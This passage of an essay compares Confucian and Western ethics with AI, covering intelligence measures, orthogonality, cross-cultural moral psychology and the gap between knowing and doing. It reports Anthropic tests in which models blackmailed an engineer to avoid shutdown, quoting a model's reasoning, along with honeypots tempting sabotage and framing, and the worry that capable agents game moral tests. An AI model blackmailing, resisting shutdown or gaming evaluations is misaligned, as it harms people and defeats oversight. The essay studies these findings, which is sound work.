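The information ethicist Charles Ess has proposed a way to live with such differences. He borrows pros hen ("toward one") from Aristotle, who noticed that people call food, exercise and a complexion "healthy" in different senses that all refer to health. Ess thinks cultures can likewise interpret a shared norm in ways that remain different but connected. His main example is privacy. Liberal democracies value it both for its own sake and because it supports personal autonomy. In Confucian societies,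 according to Zhu and colleagues, individual privacy has often suggested a shameful secret, but Ess finds that it has some value there too.

Ess's approach works when both interpretations of a norm support the same rule, for example that a hospital mustn't sell its patients' records. It fails when they support different rules, as they do on whether an app should show a seventeen-year-old's messages to her father. If privacy exists to let her run her own life, she may need privacy from her father most of all. If it exists to protect a family from outsiders, he is entitled to look. Both sides can say they respect privacy, but they share little more than the word. The approach needs a way to tell whether two traditions are interpreting the same norm differently or using the same name for different norms.

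The philosopher David Wong doubts that moralities must share one central norm. He set out his view in *Natural Moralities* (2006), and the publisher of *Moral Relativism and Chinese Philosophy*, a book of essays on his work, describes it as a pluralistic moral relativism. Wong thinks that people developed moralities to make cooperation possible and to help individuals live worthwhile lives. In his view, human nature limits which moralities can serve these purposes, so some are bad, but more than one is adequate. A morality centred on relationships and one centred on individual rights can both be adequate, and neither has to be a version of the other.

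Wong's relativism still lets him criticise a society's practices. If officials regularly hide their relatives' crimes, as Liu says they do, other people stop trusting them and cooperation suffers, so Wong could object without borrowing a Western principle. But he does take a position on what makes norms binding. He explains morality by what it does for people, which sounds a good deal like Xunzi, and a Kantian would reply that an obligation can bind someone even where it serves no such purpose.

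### Whether designers have to agree on the reasons

The case for relying on shared verdicts is that people have often cooperated without agreeing on the reasons for them. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in the discussions of human rights after the Second World War, told a story about opponents who said they agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), persuaded the other drafters to leave out references to God and nature. He also proposed adding the idea of ren to "reason" in Article 1, and the drafters chose the word "conscience". The text leaves open whether people have rights because of God, reason or the heart-mind, and governments with very different answers voted for it.

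The designers of an assistant for shops could do the same. They could list what it should refuse to do, check the list with Kantians, utilitarians and Confucians, and drop any item that one group can't accept. They can't wait for philosophers to agree on the source of obligation, which has been disputed for more than two thousand years, because shops need to deal with problems such as late parcels the same day.

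The argument against inferring shared principles from shared verdicts is that any list of verdicts fits many different principles. Someone who says "Don't lie about the courier" and "Don't break your promises" might reject all deception, only harmful deception, or only deception of people who rely on the speaker. These principles give different answers when a man with dementia asks a home assistant where his wife is, four years after her death. If the assistant tells him she died, he will grieve as if he had just heard, and tomorrow he will ask again. A utilitarian might have the assistant say that she is out. A Kantian would want it to avoid the lie, perhaps by asking him to talk about her. A Confucian might first ask what the man's son should say, and then whether an assistant with no family tie to him may say it too. Their agreement about the courier doesn't settle what the assistant should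 say.

Agreement on verdicts is therefore enough for a machine that handles a narrow range of cases and passes the rest to a person, but not for a general assistant. Even for a general assistant, designers probably need people to agree only on which considerations count, such as honesty, the father's distress and the family's wishes, and on who decides when these conflict, rather than on what makes norms binding. Ess and Vallor offer some hope of agreement on which considerations count. Agreement on who decides is harder, because Confucians and their critics both accept that the sheep's owner and the thief's father matter but still disagree about which matters more. If the developers of an assistant don't choose a weighting, its training will produce one anyway, and the families who use it won't know whose judgment they are getting.

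## How cultures differ on intelligence and moral judgment

When a developer describes a new AI assistant as more intelligent than the last one, customers probably expect it to do more of what they ask, but not to be more honest. Translators sometimes use "intelligence" for zhi, the Confucian virtue of wisdom, which includes telling right from wrong. An assistant that wrote a brilliant letter blaming a courier for not delivering a parcel nobody had packed would therefore show a lack of zhi. Developers need to know whether these uses of "intelligence" reflect different views of the mind or only different meanings of the word, because the answer affects what they should test.

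### A formula for intelligence

The best-known mathematical definition comes from two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and found a common idea in them, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

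Υ is the intelligence score of an agent, π. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, so π could be a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a chess game or a customer's inbox, and it sends the agent observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent expects to collect in a given environment, and Σ adds up the results for every environment in E.

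The remaining term, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, sets each environment's weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

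Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards does better, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the same problem makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

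Economists and statisticians who study decisions raise a different objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

If *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* is right about this, the weights need a different justification. Even with one, the formula would not specify the agent's goals. The agent tries to collect reward, and Legg and Hutter place almost no restriction on what earns it. Some environments in E reward honest apologies to customers, and others that are just as simple reward convincing lies. An agent that lies whenever lying earns more reward will therefore score slightly higher than an otherwise identical agent that always tells the truth.

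Legg and Hutter argue that their definition doesn't depend on any particular culture, because computation works the same way everywhere. They admit that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs whose lengths they compare. They defend their formula as a formal version of a mainstream definition, but culture may also have influenced that definition, since the ten definitions they started from all came from European and American psychology. In one of the ten, the American psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain within their own sociocultural context. Ten years before Legg and Hutter's paper, Sternberg had helped study what people in Taiwan meant by intelligence.

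### Wisdom and cleverness in the Confucian texts

In 1997 Sternberg and the psychologist Shih-ying Yang published a review of what ancient Chinese philosophers thought about intelligence. According to *Human Abilities*, they found that the Confucian view stresses benevolence and doing what is right, along with lifelong effort and enjoyment in learning. The Taoist view stresses humility, self-knowledge and freedom from conventional standards of judgment.

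*Taiwanese-Chinese Immigrants' Conceptions of Intelligence* (Chung, 2009) connects the Confucian view of intelligence mainly with zhi and ren. Someone with zhi has mastered ritual, practises ren and yi, and can tell when it is appropriate to act. Zhi ranks below ren. In *Analects* 15.33, Confucius says that people who gain something through zhi will lose it if they can't keep it through ren. Effort matters more than talent in this view, and according to the *Doctrine of the Mean*, even a slow person will become intelligent by trying a hundred times where others try once. Quick learners score higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, because an agent that needs a hundred attempts usually misses the rewards for the first ninety-nine.

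This evidence depends heavily on which Chinese word is taken to mean "intelligence". Zhi is one of Mencius's four virtues, so a study that treats it as intelligence is bound to find morality. Pang, Esping and Plucker, in *Confucian Conceptions of Human Intelligence*, credit Confucius with a view that includes problem-solving, verbal fluency, flexible thinking, self-knowledge and the ability to recognise intelligence in others, all of which a swindler could have. The everyday word for clever, *congming*, combines characters for sharp hearing and clear sight, and according to a Chinese proverb, clever people can be blinded by their own cleverness. Even zhi isn't always praise, since in *Mencius* 4B26 Mencius complains about clever people who force their conclusions.

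### What people in Taiwan said

In *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked people to describe an intelligent person. The answers produced a list of 120 attributes, including being kind and compassionate, reacting quickly to sudden changes, and enjoying new knowledge. Other participants then rated either how often intelligent people show each attribute or how important it is to being intelligent.

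The researchers looked for groups of attributes whose ratings rose and fell together. The frequency ratings produced five groups: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence (dealing with others), intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-promotion and intellectual self-effacement. The importance ratings produced four: interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence combined, intellectual enjoyment, intellectual self-assertion and general cognitive ability.

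Chung repeated the study with Taiwanese immigrants in Canada, 171 of whom rated frequency and 169 importance. The same statistical method again produced general cognitive, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence, but the other groups were replaced by a new one, which Chung called intellectual detachment and which includes being stubborn, lonely and argumentative. Chung can't tell whether the differences came from living in Canada or from changes in Taiwan between the studies. Some of the volunteers came from student associations and religious groups, so they may not be typical even of immigrants.

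Chung found that participants who identified more strongly with Taiwanese culture tended to give higher frequency ratings to general cognitive ability, while those who identified more strongly with Canadian culture tended to give higher ones to interpersonal intelligence. Both correlations were weak, a little under 0.2, but this result runs counter to the view that Chinese people think of intelligence as social and Westerners think of it as cognitive. Chung also describes a 1981 study by Sternberg and colleagues in which American experts and laypeople both described intelligence in terms of problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence.

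The cultures may still differ in emphasis. Chung reports a 1993 study in which Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg asked parents in the United States what makes a first-grader intelligent. Immigrant parents from Cambodia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam put motivation and social skills above cognitive abilities, and Anglo-American parents did the reverse. But having social skills is different from knowing right from wrong, since a person who understands what a customer wants to hear could use that understanding to apologise well or to lie well.

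### Who seems wise

"Wisdom" may be a fairer English equivalent of *zhi*. In Taiwan, the usual term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhihui*, contains a word that also means wisdom. Maksim Rudnev and colleagues studied perceptions of wisdom in *Dimensions of Wisdom Perception across Twelve Countries on Five Continents* (2024). About 2,700 people, from 16 groups chosen because they were easy to recruit, thought about someone making a difficult decision with no clear right answer. Participants compared scientists, politicians, teachers and other figures, as well as themselves, on 19 characteristics, and then rated how wise each was.

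In all the regions studied, the ratings fell along two dimensions: reflective orientation, such as thinking before acting, and socio-emotional awareness, such as caring about other people's feelings. Participants gave the highest wisdom ratings to people high in both. The people they considered least wise were unreflective but moderately aware of others.

This counts against the idea that only Confucian cultures connect wisdom with concern for other people. It is weaker evidence that everyone means the same thing by wisdom, because the researchers chose the 19 characteristics and participants couldn't add their own. Neither dimension is quite what Mencius had in mind, because a thoughtful, considerate person can still approve of something wrong, especially when someone they like is doing it.

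### What people call immoral

In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Emma Buchtel and colleagues collected examples of bad behaviour from ordinary people and compared which ones Chinese and Western participants called immoral, in two studies with 609 and 480 people. In a third study, with 443 people, they tested whether the acts that people called immoral stood out as especially harmful or especially uncivilised. Westerners tied immorality closely to harm. Chinese participants were more likely to call an act immoral if it was uncivilised, such as spitting in the street, than if it was exceptionally harmful.

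The Chinese participants were using the word *budaode*, which dictionaries translate as "immoral", and a speaker may prefer a stronger word for a killing, so their answers don't show that they thought spitting was worse than murder. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (2018), by Vilius Dranseika and colleagues, followed this up. Americans distinguished sharply between typical immoral behaviour and typical uncultured behaviour, while speakers of Mandarin in mainland China distinguished much less between *budaode* and *buwenming*, "uncivilised". Part of the difference is therefore in the vocabulary, but the vocabulary matters because the Confucian texts also treat manners as part of being good. A shop owner who answers an elderly customer curtly has harmed nobody much, but a Confucian could still think the owner had done something wrong.

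### Moral reasoning and moral choices

Psychologists have also compared the reasons people give for moral judgments. Kohlberg's interviewers asked, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the explanation rather than the answer. Kohlberg claimed that the stages of moral development are the same in every culture and end in independent principles. Roetz applied these stages to the early Confucians. Kohlberg also thought moral development requires intellectual development but doesn't follow from it automatically.

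John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development* (1985). The early and middle stages of Kohlberg's model of moral development appeared nearly everywhere. Reasoning from independent principles was rare in every population, and researchers didn't find it at all in village and tribal societies. Snarey thought the scoring was partly to blame. For example, members of Israeli kibbutzim gave serious arguments based on solidarity with their community, but these didn't fit well into any category in Kohlberg's scoring manual. A Confucian argument about what a son owes his father could easily be just as hard to score.

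John Gibbs, Snarey and others returned to the question in *Moral Judgment Development across Cultures* (2007), reviewing 75 studies from 23 countries. Most of the studies were more recent, and all had used a different questionnaire, in which people say how important it is to keep promises, tell the truth or help their parents, and why. People in all these countries tended to move from superficial reasons to more mature ones, and they generally agreed that these things mattered. However, the questionnaire doesn't score anything beyond the middle stages, so the results can't support Kohlberg's claim about independent principles.

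The largest comparison of moral choices was an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Players chose who would die in an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car. The game gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, players preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

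The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their players' choices were. This gave a Western cluster, an Eastern one and a Southern one that included much of Latin America. Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young, which fits the Confucian respect for elders. But the cluster also included Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so Confucianism can't be the whole explanation. The players had chosen to visit the site, and many of them were young, male and educated.

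The game also gave players no way to say that a car should ignore age, sex and status, as Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). When Bigman and Gray offered people that option, most took it. A designer who read the original results as public support for cars that discriminate by age would have been misled.

Two later projects used the philosophers' trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several others. Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries and found that diverting a trolley onto one person was more acceptable in every country than pushing someone in front of it. Approval of sacrificing someone varied by country and was lower where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested people in 45 countries, which they grouped into the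 Moral Machine's three clusters. In all three, people objected more when the killing required physical force. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between a country's collectivism and its answers.

The shared reaction to pushing shows agreement only about verdicts in emergencies that hardly anyone will face. None of these choices involves a parent, a teacher or an employer, and a Confucian would most expect to disagree with a utilitarian about choices that do.

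### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be far better than any human at planning, and use this ability to count the grains of sand on a beach or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom therefore argued against relying on the hope, which some people hold, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and want to do it.

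Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His case is easiest to make to someone who agrees with Hume that reasoning alone doesn't supply motives, but he doesn't think it requires Hume to be right. Even if beliefs about right and wrong do move an agent, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them. And if full rationality includes caring about the right things, as Kantians think, a machine could still plan very well without being fully rational. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a typical machine will have strange goals. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to be stupid.

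Legg and Hutter's formula fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis almost by definition, since AIXI would pursue whatever its environment rewarded. For Mencius, by contrast, someone who can't tell right from wrong lacks zhi (wisdom), however good they are at getting what they want. This seems to contradict Bostrom's thesis directly.

Bostrom's paperclip machine probably isn't a counterexample to Mencius's view of *zhi* (智, wisdom), though the argument for this has to go beyond anything Mencius or Bostrom wrote. Mencius knew about clever people with bad judgment, and he used a different word, *cai* (才, talent), for what they had. When Pencheng Kuo took office in Qi, Mencius predicted that he would die, and he was soon killed. Mencius explained that the man had a little *cai* but had never learned the great Way of the gentleman, which was just enough to get him killed (7B29). Confucius likewise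 says that if someone had talents as fine as the Duke of Zhou's but was arrogant and mean, the rest of him wouldn't be worth a look (8.11). If *cai* is the nearest word to Bostrom's "intelligence", Mencius and Confucius both accepted that intelligence can exist without goodness, and the paperclip machine would have *cai* but no *zhi*.

The people who described intelligence for Yang and Sternberg seem to have made the same allowance. The attributes they listed include "uses intelligence for harmful purposes" and not necessarily having wisdom.

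A stronger Confucian claim would be a real disagreement between the two traditions. *Analects* 15.33 can be read as predicting that people who succeed through cleverness alone will eventually fail. Later Confucians' favourite example was the state of Qin, which conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE and collapsed about fifteen years later. The Han writer Jia Yi blamed the collapse on its failure to practise ren and yi. Perhaps nobody can govern people for long without caring about them, because a ruler who doesn't care will miss what they are about to do. If this were true of every possible agent, very great competence at dealing with people would require some goodness.

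Qin's history is weak evidence for such a general claim. Its rulers might have stayed in power by carefully imitating benevolence, and a machine that needed people's cooperation could do the same. Qin was also competent enough to conquer the other states before it fell, so its fall came too late to protect them.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that warnings about superintelligent machines rely on two different ideas of intelligence. A machine would need *general* intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to pursue given goals. A generally intelligent machine, they suggest, could also reflect on its goals. A Confucian would agree that full intelligence includes such reflection. But a machine that can question a goal won't necessarily give it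 up, and it would need some standard to judge its goals by. Mencius thought people are born with such a standard, whereas a machine would have to get one from its makers or its training.

### Testing competence and discernment together

If intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee moral discernment, developers have to test for both, and they could do so with the same tasks. An examiner might give an assistant a hundred ordinary requests from shops, thirty of which contain a hidden problem, such as an order record showing that nobody packed the parcel. The examiner would score whether the assistant did the work well and whether it noticed the problem. The seventy requests without a problem are needed because otherwise an assistant could get full marks for discernment by objecting to everything.

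Such a test would also show where the two abilities overlap. An assistant that never opens the order record can't know that the email is false, so what looks like a moral failure may be careless reading. Writing the lie after reading the record is a different defect, which a better memory won't fix.

The developer then has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one assistant gets 0.95 for competence and 0.5 for discernment, and another gets 0.7 for both. Averaging ranks the first higher (0.725 to 0.7), while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.49 to 0.475). Averaging lets skill make up for poor judgment, which Confucius refused to allow even for talents like the Duke of Zhou's. Multiplying is closer to his view, but it still lets a large enough gain in skill offset a loss of judgment.

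It would be better to keep the scores for competence and discernment separate and demand more discernment as competence rises. An assistant that will write any lie is a nuisance if it is clumsy, but it could ruin a courier company if it can write ten thousand convincing lies in an afternoon. A developer could set a minimum discernment score for each kind of work and not use the assistant where it scores below that minimum. This rule fits the views of both Bostrom and the Confucians, though neither proposed it.

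The most serious difficulty is that a moral test is itself an environment with rewards, so a machine that is good at achieving goals will be good at passing it, however it would behave elsewhere. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. She also objects that many values have a right amount rather than a maximum. Courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible, and an assistant rewarded for every objection would object too often.

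Schmer-Galunder traces the habit of treating values as things to maximise to Western ideas of rationality, and says that it is foreign to Confucian ethics. This is accurate about Confucianism but less so about Chinese thought as a whole, since Mozi judged practices by whether they benefited people overall. Her objection also applies more to *training* on a discernment score than to having one. Developers could keep some test cases out of training and change them often, though they will be strongly tempted to train on them when a competitor's assistant scores higher.

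A discernment score also depends on who decides which problems an assistant should notice, and Buchtel's participants would not all have chosen the same ones. Nearly all of them would presumably mark down an assistant for lying about the courier, but they might disagree about a reply that was accurate but rude. A discernment score therefore can't be free of culture, as Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to be. A shop in Taipei couldn't learn much about how an assistant will speak to its older customers from a high score given by judges in Leeds. Developers can at least report results for honesty and courtesy separately and say who the judges were.

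## Why knowing what is right may not lead to doing it

An assistant could get full marks for discernment in conversation and still send the false email once it has access to the shop's mailbox. Likewise, the shop owner may agree over dinner that it's wrong to blame the courier, and then do it the next morning. Most people would say that the owner knew better, but the Neo-Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming would have said that the owner didn't know it was wrong.

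### Filial piety and a bad smell

Wang Yangming was living in exile in south-west China in 1508 when he had a "great enlightenment", and the next year he began to teach that knowledge and action are one. According to Lederman (2022), in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*, this became one of the most celebrated doctrines in Chinese thought. Wang meant it partly as a remedy for how scholars of his day approached learning. They tried to perfect their knowledge before applying it, and Lederman reports Wang's complaint that many of them therefore died without acting.

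Wang's student Xu Ai objected that many people know they should be filial to their parents and respectful to their elder brothers but aren't, so knowing and acting must be two things. Wang answered that selfish desires had separated the two in such people, and that someone who doesn't act on what he seems to know doesn't yet know it. He used the example of hating a bad smell, from the *Great Learning*. Smelling it belongs to knowledge and hating it belongs to action, but nobody smells it first and then decides to hate it. A man with a blocked nose may see something rotten in front of him and not mind it much, because he hasn't smelled it. Similarly, Wang said, a son who can talk about filial piety doesn't know it unless he has practised it.

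The example of hating a bad smell works best for reactions. A person can hate a smell without leaving the room, as plumbers often do. Wang counts the hatred itself as action. Elsewhere he says that a thought is already action as soon as it stirs, to warn people who indulge bad thoughts because they never carry them out. But Xu Ai was asking about sons who don't look after their parents, and a son can feel a pang for his father and still do nothing to help him.

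When critics pressed him with such cases, Wang Yangming limited his claim to what he sometimes called genuine knowledge (*zhen zhi*, 真知). Wang Fuzhi, a philosopher of the following century, complained that what Wang Yangming called knowledge wasn't knowledge. In Lederman's sharper version of this objection, the doctrine is true by definition and uninformative if "genuine knowledge" just means knowledge that comes with action.

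To answer the objection, a defender of Wang has to explain what genuine knowledge is without mentioning action. Lederman proposes that it is a kind of self-knowledge. Wang believed that everyone has *liangzhi* (良知), a faculty much like conscience. On Lederman's reading, it always gives people some knowledge of their inclinations, but they may also hold beliefs that conflict with that knowledge. The shop owner may recognise through conscience that the urge to blame the courier is bad, while also believing that this is just how business works. Genuine knowledge is what the owner would have without the conflicting belief. Lederman takes Wang to claim that people without this conflict in their beliefs also have no conflict in their motives, and that they therefore act well. The doctrine isn't trivial, because both claims could be false.

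Lederman contrasts his introspective model with a perceptual reading, which he finds in David Nivison, Philip Ivanhoe, Stephen Angle and others. On that reading, genuine knowledge can include noticing what is happening around us. For example, a son hears his father coughing at night, hears it as a call for help, and is already getting up. Lederman holds that hearing the cough is never part of genuine knowledge. On his account, the son's genuine knowledge is about his own mind, such as that his wish to get up is good. Ivanhoe criticized the introspective model in an essay, and Lederman replied in *Response to Ivanhoe* (2022).

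The example of the bad smell seems to favour the perceptual reading, since the smell comes from outside the person. But the *Great Learning* uses the example to explain what it means not to deceive oneself, and self-deception seems very similar to the conflict Lederman describes. Liangjian Liu objects in *From Talking Idly to Realizing the Ben Ti of Knowledge and Action* that Wang's doctrine is meant to change how people live and that scholars shouldn't reduce it to a theory. This objection is faithful to Wang's purpose, but Xu Ai wanted to know whether the doctrine was true before he tried to live by it.

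### Weakness of will

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows what is best does something else. Aristotle replies in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly contradicts what people observe. A person can judge correctly what to do and then give way to a desire, which Aristotle calls *akrasia*, usually translated as weakness of will.

Aristotle's explanation of how this happens moves him closer to Socrates, and Wang could have accepted nearly all of it. People can have knowledge without using it, as they do when they are asleep or drunk. The shop owner may believe that nobody should lie to customers, but the wish to calm an angry one keeps the owner from applying that belief to the sentence on the screen. The owner may even say "I know I shouldn't". Aristotle compares such remarks to a drunk reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and to beginners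 who can string the words of a subject together but don't yet know it, because knowledge takes time to become part of them.

The two accounts seem to disagree about people who do the right thing reluctantly. Aristotle's self-controlled person does what is right despite a strong desire not to. Aristotle ranks this person below the virtuous one, who has no such desire, but thinks both know what is right. If Lederman is right that genuine knowledge goes with freedom from conflicting motives, a son who has to force himself to visit his sick father lacks that knowledge, even though he goes.

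Modern philosophers ask more generally whether judging an act to be wrong gives a person any motive to avoid it. Internalists hold that it must, while externalists hold that the motive comes from elsewhere, such as a desire to do what is right. Externalists can cite Foot's amoral man, who admits that his lie is wrong. Internalists sometimes reply that he uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, which is much the same reply Wang gave Xu Ai.

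Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) on the grounds that people's motives reliably follow their moral judgments. If a friend convinces a voter that it is right to vote for a different party, the voter normally becomes motivated to do so. An externalist can explain this by saying that people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this explanation made good people look odd, because they would care about honesty or their families only as a means to doing the right thing. Externalists can answer that many decent people do have such a desire, and that it helps them most when they aren't sure what is right.

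Severe depression is a problem for Smith's own view, because a depressed woman can judge that she ought to phone her mother and feel no pull to do it. Smith therefore claimed only that *rational* people are moved by their moral judgments. Wang Fuzhi's complaint then applies again, unless Smith can explain rationality without mentioning that such people are moved. He tried to do this by treating rationality as coherence among a person's beliefs and desires, which brought him close to the view that Lederman finds in Wang Yangming.

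### What models answer and what they do

Researchers can ask a language model what would be right and then give it the tools to do something else. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from one of these tests. The model has the goal of serving American interests and has read emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It writes that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", calls this an ethical grey area, and decides to use the affair against him because the stakes are high.

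Aristotle would probably not call this weakness of will, since a weak-willed person acts against his own conclusion, whereas this model's reasoning supports the blackmail. It looks more like the conflict Lederman describes, in which someone recognizes that an act is wrong but also holds a belief that excuses it. But the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its decision, so a transcript is weaker evidence of such a conflict than it seems.

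Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as an email account, to act with. This had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with. The researchers think that when the model was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it reverted to patterns it had learned from earlier training text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on their makers. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude.

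In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in a setting with no moral content (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026). An openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs and knew the best move in every position.

For each decision they estimated what the model took its situation to be, by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. They also estimated how much it valued each situation, by working backwards from the moves it made. The belief-action gap, *R*, combines the two:

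$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here *q* is the estimated belief, which gives a probability for each situation *s* the model might be in. *T*(*s*,*a*) is the situation that follows from taking action *a* in *s*, *g* is the value the model assigns to that situation, and 𝔼 is an average weighted by the probabilities. *R* is the value of the best action minus the value of the action the model took, both calculated from the model's estimated beliefs and its own values. If the best action is worth 1.0 and the model takes one worth 0.4, *R* is 0.6.

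The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The drop was similar, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where the classifiers had read the model's situation correctly both times. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

Oddly, the estimated beliefs became vaguer as the gap shrank. In positions the classifiers hadn't seen, their accuracy at identifying the model's location fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it already had rather than gain more.

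The measure has some weaknesses. The value estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the estimates separately for the two conditions, so some of the drop may come from a change in the estimates themselves. And unlike the shop owner, who has a motive for sending the email, a model has no motive to walk into a wall.

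### Teaching behaviour and teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know what kind of training closes the gap between knowing what is right and doing it in moral cases. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. The model did what the scenario tempted it to do 22% of the time, on average. They then further trained copies of the model on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads.

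| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of temptations, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

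The AI resisted temptation in every example in the first three training sets, so the copies learned from the same good behaviour. In the first set, it often just moved on to something else. For the next, the researchers generated the answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully and oppose deception, which they deleted before training. In these answers, the AI explained more fully why it was refusing. Training on good behaviour alone lowered the rate by 7 percentage points, compared with about 19 when the answers also contained better reasoning.

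The advice set is more surprising because its examples don't tempt the AI to misbehave. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be free to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong when an automated response blacked out 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. To make such examples, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's model constitution, the written statement of values used in training Claude. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour in the honeypots rose from about 1% to 19%.

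Training on reasons also seems to carry over better to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The advice-trained copy also did better than the copies trained on temptations in a broader automated assessment. In a separate experiment with a different starting model, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was written with blackmail in mind.

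These are large differences, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The added instructions covered honesty, openness and deference to people as well as careful thought, and the rewriting step could improve the advice along with the explanation. The researchers also found that training on well-behaved answers helped more when an instruction to stop at nothing preceded them, which can't be because the answers contained better reasons. A cleaner test would keep every decision the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones of the same length. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and demonstrating behaviour together works best. They also acknowledge that they tested mostly smaller models from one company, and that Claude might still do harm in some scenarios.

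### Did Anthropic train Claude on Wang's idea?

In *Alternative AI Philosophy* (September 2026), an article about Daoism and education, Xie reports that Lederman incorporated Wang's concept of genuine knowledge into Claude's design and training. According to Xie, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model to put Wang's framework into practice, and every later model has done very well on tests of agentic misalignment. Xie treats this as evidence that non-Western philosophy can contribute new theory to AI. If Xie's account were true, it would describe the most important practical result in the comparison between the two traditions.

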